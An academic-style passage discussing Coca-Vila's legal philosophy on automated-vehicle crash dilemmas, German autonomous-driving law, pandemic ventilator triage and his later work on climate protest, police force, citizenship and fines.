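Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, object to treating such crashes as moral dilemmas. In their view, a moral question is about what I should do with regard to other people's interests, and a political question is about what we should do, given our ends and the means available. They consider how to program cars mostly a political question. They build on Johannes Himmelreich and Heather Roff, who would rather study ordinary traffic, such as a car approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility, than rare crashes with known outcomes.

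Coca-Vila agrees that the decision belongs to the legislature, but he gives it much less freedom. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues would let each political community choose and rank its ultimate ends. A community that put saving lives first could adopt the harm-minimising car, which Coca-Vila thinks no liberal legal order may do.

Survey support for that car seems to depend on whether people can choose equal treatment. In the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million decisions online, saving more lives was one of the strongest preferences, but participants had to choose a side. A smaller study by Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment. By Hölzer's reading of its data in *Enter Technico* (2025), 81.6 per cent did so and only 17.9 per cent still preferred to save more lives. A recent book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair reverses these figures, which Hölzer thinks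 is a mistake. In Bigman and Gray's study, 53.1 per cent also preferred to spare people who obeyed the traffic rules.

If Hölzer is right, public opinion is closer to Coca-Vila than the Moral Machine suggests. Coca-Vila would not use this as an argument, because he wants cars to do what is fair, not what people do or want, which is often irrational.

### What German law settles

Coca-Vila's answers date from January 2017. Later that year, a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving published its rules. It prohibited distinguishing between people by personal features and offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Its members could not agree on how to explain this combination. The commission also held that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not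 involved. This fits Coca-Vila's answer about the pavement but is hard to reconcile with his answer about the emergency lane.

The German Act on Autonomous Driving of July 2021 adopted only some of these rules. It requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life priority over other interests. If it must endanger one life or another, it may not weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

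A decree of June 2022 adds that the system may not give the protection of other people lower priority than that of the car's occupants. The rule was a response to a Mercedes representative who had said the company's cars would put their occupants first.

German law therefore rejects the selfish car and the ranking of lives, as Coca-Vila does. It has no rule on lotteries or emergency lanes, and it does not specify whether a car may kill one person to save several or whether a victim's carelessness counts. Carelessness is conduct and not obviously a personal characteristic, so his answer about the ten pedestrians may be compatible with the Act, but a manufacturer could not infer that answer from the text.

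### What current cars can do

Coca-Vila opened his article with the manufacturers' forecast that fully autonomous cars would be on sale by 2020. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) also gave 2020 as the planned start of sales. The forecast was wrong if it meant a car that can drive itself anywhere. Arizona has allowed commercial passenger services without a human driver since 2021, but a car that drives itself well in one environment may not do so in another.

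Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, wrote in December 2025 that the systems now feasible and legal are designed for relatively clear and simple conditions. He concentrates on two levels of automation he considers realistic today, one in which the driver must supervise constantly and one in which the driver must be ready to take over on request. He expects automated and human-driven cars to share the roads for decades.

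Coca-Vila expressly set technical problems aside, but they affect some of his rules more than others. According to Hölzer, current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. A car that must not rank lives or add them up does not need this information, but it would need to judge who caused the danger and how badly each person would be hurt. A car can measure a motorcyclist's following distance, but assessing a pedestrian's carelessness would be much harder.

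Hölzer proposes that cars should brake by default and not swerve. He points to United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. It permits an evasive manoeuvre only if the manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking, does not cause a collision with another road user in the car's path, and does not force another vehicle to slow down unmanageably.

A car that followed those conditions in Coca-Vila's cases would stay off the pavement and would not swerve into the cyclist, as he wants. But it would also stay out of the emergency lane where the children are, and would not change lanes to hit the rider with the helmet. In Otto's case, a car that braked by default would save the pedestrian every time, so the motorcyclist would never get the even chance that Coca-Vila thinks he is owed.

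## Hospital triage and other later work

During the COVID-19 pandemic, European hospitals ran short of ventilators and staff to operate them, and doctors had to choose between patients. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator is in much the same legal position as the father with two drowning sons, so Coca-Vila's subject now had practical consequences. A growing number of criminal lawyers, most of them German, argued that the law should help doctors save as many people as possible. In *Triaje y colisión de deberes jurídico-penal*, Coca Vila (2021) called this a "utilitarian turn" and opposed it.

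He denies that a doctor must choose the patient with the better prognosis or the longer life expectancy. He also denies that a doctor may take a ventilator away from one patient to save another whose prognosis is better.

### Two new patients and one ventilator

Suppose a woman and a man reach the hospital together. Both will certainly die without a ventilator, and only one ventilator is free. With it, the woman has a 90 per cent chance of survival and the man 40 per cent. In Coca-Vila's view, the doctor may treat either patient, just as the father may save either son. A doctor who breaks a hospital guideline by choosing the man may be in trouble with her employer, but she has not committed homicide.

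Before the pandemic, few criminal lawyers disputed that a doctor with one ventilator and two patients could choose whom to treat. But the textbook case assumes that either patient would almost certainly survive on the ventilator, and the new dispute is about patients whose chances differ. Supporters of ranking by prognosis point out that the law already ranks patients this way for organ transplants. The German Transplantation Act names urgency and prospect of success as criteria, and a Spanish decree requires efficient use of donated organs. Supporters also argue that prognosis is a medical fact and, unlike race or sex, a neutral criterion.

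The German scholar Elisa Hoven would also consider life expectancy. She argues that although every human being has the same value, more years of life are worth more than fewer, since anyone would pay more for fifty extra years than for five. Coca Vila accepts that a person may reasonably prefer fifty years to five for herself, but he denies that this gives somebody with five years left a reason to die for somebody with fifty. Hoven also appeals to what people would choose if they did not know which patient they would be. Coca Vila answers, as he did to the similar argument about a prior agreement, that the law must justify its decision to the actual person who loses.

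Coca-Vila is less convincing about organ allocation. He says that principles for distributing resources across a population do not settle what one doctor owes to two particular patients. But a transplant centre also chooses between particular patients, and one of them may die waiting.

The philosopher John Harris gives another argument for considering age. He holds that everyone should have a fair chance to live a reasonable span, about seventy years, so death at eighty is a misfortune but death at thirty is unfair. Coca-Vila replies that the Spanish constitution protects a right to life, not a right to a certain number of years. María Lucila Tuñón Corti, who commented on his manuscript, is more sympathetic to Harris and later returned to the question in *¿La edad como criterio de triaje?* (Tuñón Corti 2023).

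Coca-Vila's best point is that if the doctor were bound to favor the woman for her better prognosis, treating the man instead would be an unlawful killing, and her family could use force to prevent it. Some of his opponents avoid saying this. Karsten Gaede and his co-authors treat prognosis as relevant when the difference is large, but do not clearly say whether the doctor must then follow it. Tatjana Hörnle says that a doctor may consider prognosis but need not. Coca-Vila objects that two duties are either equal or unequal, but when both patients are new, her rule leaves the doctor as free to choose as his does.

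He applies the same reasoning to a doctor who keeps the last intensive-care bed empty for younger patients with better chances. They will probably arrive within hours, but an elderly patient needs the bed now. He thinks the doctor must admit the elderly patient if treatment is medically indicated, meaning it has a realistic prospect of helping, because the future patients' lives do not outweigh the elderly patient's. By contrast, a lone lifeguard may ignore a bather's jellyfish sting to keep watch over a crowded beach, because the lives at risk substantially outweigh a sting.

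He also considers whether an emergency might suspend the ordinary rules. His mentor Michael Pawlik has argued, in discussing hijacked aircraft, that citizens who benefit from a liberal state may owe it even their lives when its existence is threatened. Coca-Vila leaves open whether such a duty exists, but argues that the pandemic, which had killed about 54,000 people in Spain by January 2021, was a tragedy that did not endanger the state.

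### Why prognosis does not bind the doctor

In the triage article, Coca-Vila still considers the likelihood of harm, as he does in his book, but no longer considers the chance that a rescue will succeed. He accepts that a duty to prevent an imminent death comes before a duty to prevent a remote risk of death. But the man and the woman will both die without the ventilator, so the danger to each is the same. In his view, the man's right to life does not weigh less just because the woman would benefit more from treatment.

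This is defensible as a view about need. A patient with a 20 per cent risk of dying will probably survive without help, whereas a patient with a 20 per cent chance on the ventilator has no other chance. But the view is hard to reconcile with the book, where a large difference in interests can be decisive. Hoven and her co-author Hahn would give prognosis weight in extreme cases, such as 5 per cent against 95 per cent. If the chance of success counts at all, that looks like a large difference. Coca-Vila would have to say that the chance of success never counts between two lives, which would restrict his general method.

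Prognosis also matters in Coca-Vila's own account when it is extremely poor. If treatment is so unlikely to succeed that it is no longer medically indicated, the doctor has no duty to provide it and must treat the other patient. The Colombian scholar Hernán Orozco López finds this inconsistent. In a debate published as Coca Vila and Orozco López (2021), *Triaje ex post*, he argues that if prognosis can determine whether a patient receives treatment at all, it can also determine who goes first. In his view, the difference remains one of degree even if the law sets a threshold at, say, 2 per cent. If the law can set that threshold, he argues, it can also set one that favours a new patient only when her chances are far better.

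Coca-Vila answers that a doctor who stops futile treatment is not comparing two patients, because she would stop even if the hospital had spare ventilators. That answer works for treatment that is truly useless, but a patient with a 1 or 2 per cent chance may still want to take it. In a note, he sets aside as a separate question whether a doctor's duty should depend on prognosis in this way.

His conclusion is therefore strongest when the patients' chances differ moderately. A doctor who chooses a patient with a 60 per cent chance over one with 75 per cent should not face a homicide charge, particularly when both figures are guesses made under pressure. When the figures are 5 and 95 per cent, his own method seems to support his opponents' view.

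### Taking a ventilator from one patient to save another

Now suppose the man has been on the ventilator since yesterday and wants to stay on it. His chance of survival is still 40 per cent. The woman arrives today with a 90 per cent chance, and no other ventilator is free. Coca-Vila holds that the doctor may not take the ventilator from the man to give it to the woman, and that doing so would be an unlawful homicide. He would not normally excuse the doctor either, though he thinks her aim of saving a life could reduce the sentence. The doctor must still give the woman whatever other care the hospital can offer.

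The German jurist Hans Welzel raised the problem before the pandemic. He imagined a clinic with three heart-lung machines, all in use, where a surgeon disconnects one patient to save a newcomer with better prospects. Welzel thought the surgeon acted unlawfully but might have an excuse if he had first consulted a colleague about the prognoses. Most criminal lawyers also considered the switch unlawful, usually because of the priority of refraining.

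Coca-Vila rejects that priority, so he has to distinguish the two patients in another way, which he does in a 2022 article in Revista Penal (*Número 49*). He argues that once the doctor has connected the man to the ventilator, the man's hope of rescue has become a settled right and he is no longer in need in the legal sense. The misfortune is therefore the woman's alone. As in the pavement case, aggressive necessity does not allow her to shift it to him, and the doctor has no more right to do so than she does.

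Hörnle and others deny that the man has such a right. They regard health care as a claim to a fair share of public resources, which the state may redistribute. They also point out that a ventilator, unlike a lifebelt, works only as long as staff keep adjusting it, so the patient never has it at his disposal. In their view, the man merely happens to be using the machine, and the doctor faces the same choice as if both patients had just arrived.

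Coca-Vila replies to both points in Revista Penal. A transplanted kidney also comes from a public system of distribution, yet nobody thinks a surgeon may take it back for a patient with better prospects. And continuous help can create as strong a claim as a single act. Someone holding a child above water after a shipwreck must keep holding him until the lifeboat comes, unless this endangers the rescuer's own life. Coca-Vila also compares the man to an injured climber already hanging from a helicopter's rope while another waits on the rock face.

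Coca-Vila thinks the law should make it clear as early as possible who is entitled to a means of rescue, because people can live together peacefully only if they can rely on such entitlements. In his book, he argued that a person becomes entitled when the rescue attempt starts. After criticism from Luís Greco, he changed this to when the rescuer unmistakably commits the means of rescue to a particular person. On either version, a patient is entitled once the doctor has intubated him, even if a tired team has connected the wrong person. Coca-Vila would probably make an exception for a patient who had bribed the doctor.

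His best evidence for the right is that everyone would call it murder if a doctor disconnected the man out of sadism. This proves less than he thinks, because a doctor who sadistically refused to connect a dying patient to an unused ventilator could also be guilty of murder, although that patient had no settled right to the machine. His opponents can agree that disconnecting a patient is homicide and still hold that a duty to save someone else justifies it.

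A harder objection, which Coca-Vila credits to a colleague, Felip i Saborit, concerns a doctor who warns each patient that the ventilator is provisional. If the patient's right comes from trust the doctor created, a clear warning should prevent that right from arising. Coca-Vila replies that the warning does not bind the patient, because objective standards determine the right to treatment. But if the doctor is a guarantor for both patients, the woman who is waiting has that right too. He doubts that a doctor is always a guarantor for someone still waiting, and under Spanish law the woman may have only a weaker claim to medical assistance. If so, the doctor's duties were unequal before anyone touched the ventilator, and the argument about trust is unnecessary.

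Orozco López's main objection is that the rule rewards luck. The man has the ventilator because he fell ill a day earlier or lives closer to a hospital, and people in the countryside will regularly arrive too late. Coca-Vila says that he does not rank patients by arrival, because the ventilator is no longer available to distribute and the only question is when the man must lose it. Yet the order of arrival will usually determine who is on the ventilator and who is the dominus. His better defence is his general rule that people must bear their own undeserved bad luck. Anyone who accepts that premise has a reason to accept the result, but Orozco López starts from the equal rights of all patients and does not accept the premise.

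It is also not obvious that the public would lose confidence in hospitals that switched patients, as some defenders of the traditional rule fear. Hörnle cites a representative survey in which only 32 per cent wanted the doctor to keep treating a patient with a 20 per cent chance when a newcomer had a 90 per cent chance.

In 2022 the German parliament made patients' short-term chance of survival the criterion for allocating scarce intensive care in an epidemic, and barred doctors from reallocating treatment already under way. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down those rules in 2025 because the federal parliament lacked the power to make them.

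### Protest, police force, citizenship and fines

Much of Coca-Vila's other work concerns what people owe others and when they may harm them. An article on self-defence against omissions uses the three classes of duty from his book. Another is about what happens to a rescuer's ordinary duties while he carries out a rescue that nobody could demand of him.

The entry *Coca Vila, Ivó* in KrimDok, a criminological database at the University of Tübingen, lists three more recent articles. One considers whether climate activists can rely on necessity when they break the law. Its Spanish title begins with the question of whether the state is "punishing the last citizens", an allusion to the protest group Last Generation. He and Hörnle also lead a project on such groups, which commit minor offences to draw attention to climate change. The topic is close to his earlier work on aggressive necessity,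 because a protester who blocks a road imposes a burden on drivers in the name of a much larger interest. Climate protest also raises the question of whether a citizen may act on such an interest when a democratic government has chosen a different policy, a question that hardly arises with drowning children.

The article on lethal force by the Spanish police treats shooting an attacker dead to save a victim as something an officer may have a duty to do, and connects it with the offence of failing to give aid. Of his later work, this is the closest to the collision of duties, since the officer must refrain from killing and must also protect the person under attack. The case is easier than the hospital cases because the attacker is responsible for the attack.

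His German article on stripping terrorists of their citizenship belongs more to the theory of punishment, since it examines the measure as something that resembles a criminal penalty. In a project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, he and Valerij Zisman are examining the wider question of what role the relationship between offender and state should play in making punishment legitimate. Some influential scholars think that a bond of citizenship between the two helps to do so. This idea is related to Pawlik's view that citizens owe something to the state that protects their freedom, but it is difficult to apply to foreigners, whom states routinely punish.

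Coca-Vila's project on fines is a separate line of work, because it concerns the state and a convicted offender rather than two people competing for the same rescue. Theorists of punishment write almost entirely about prison, although fines make up about 80 per cent of criminal penalties in Germany.
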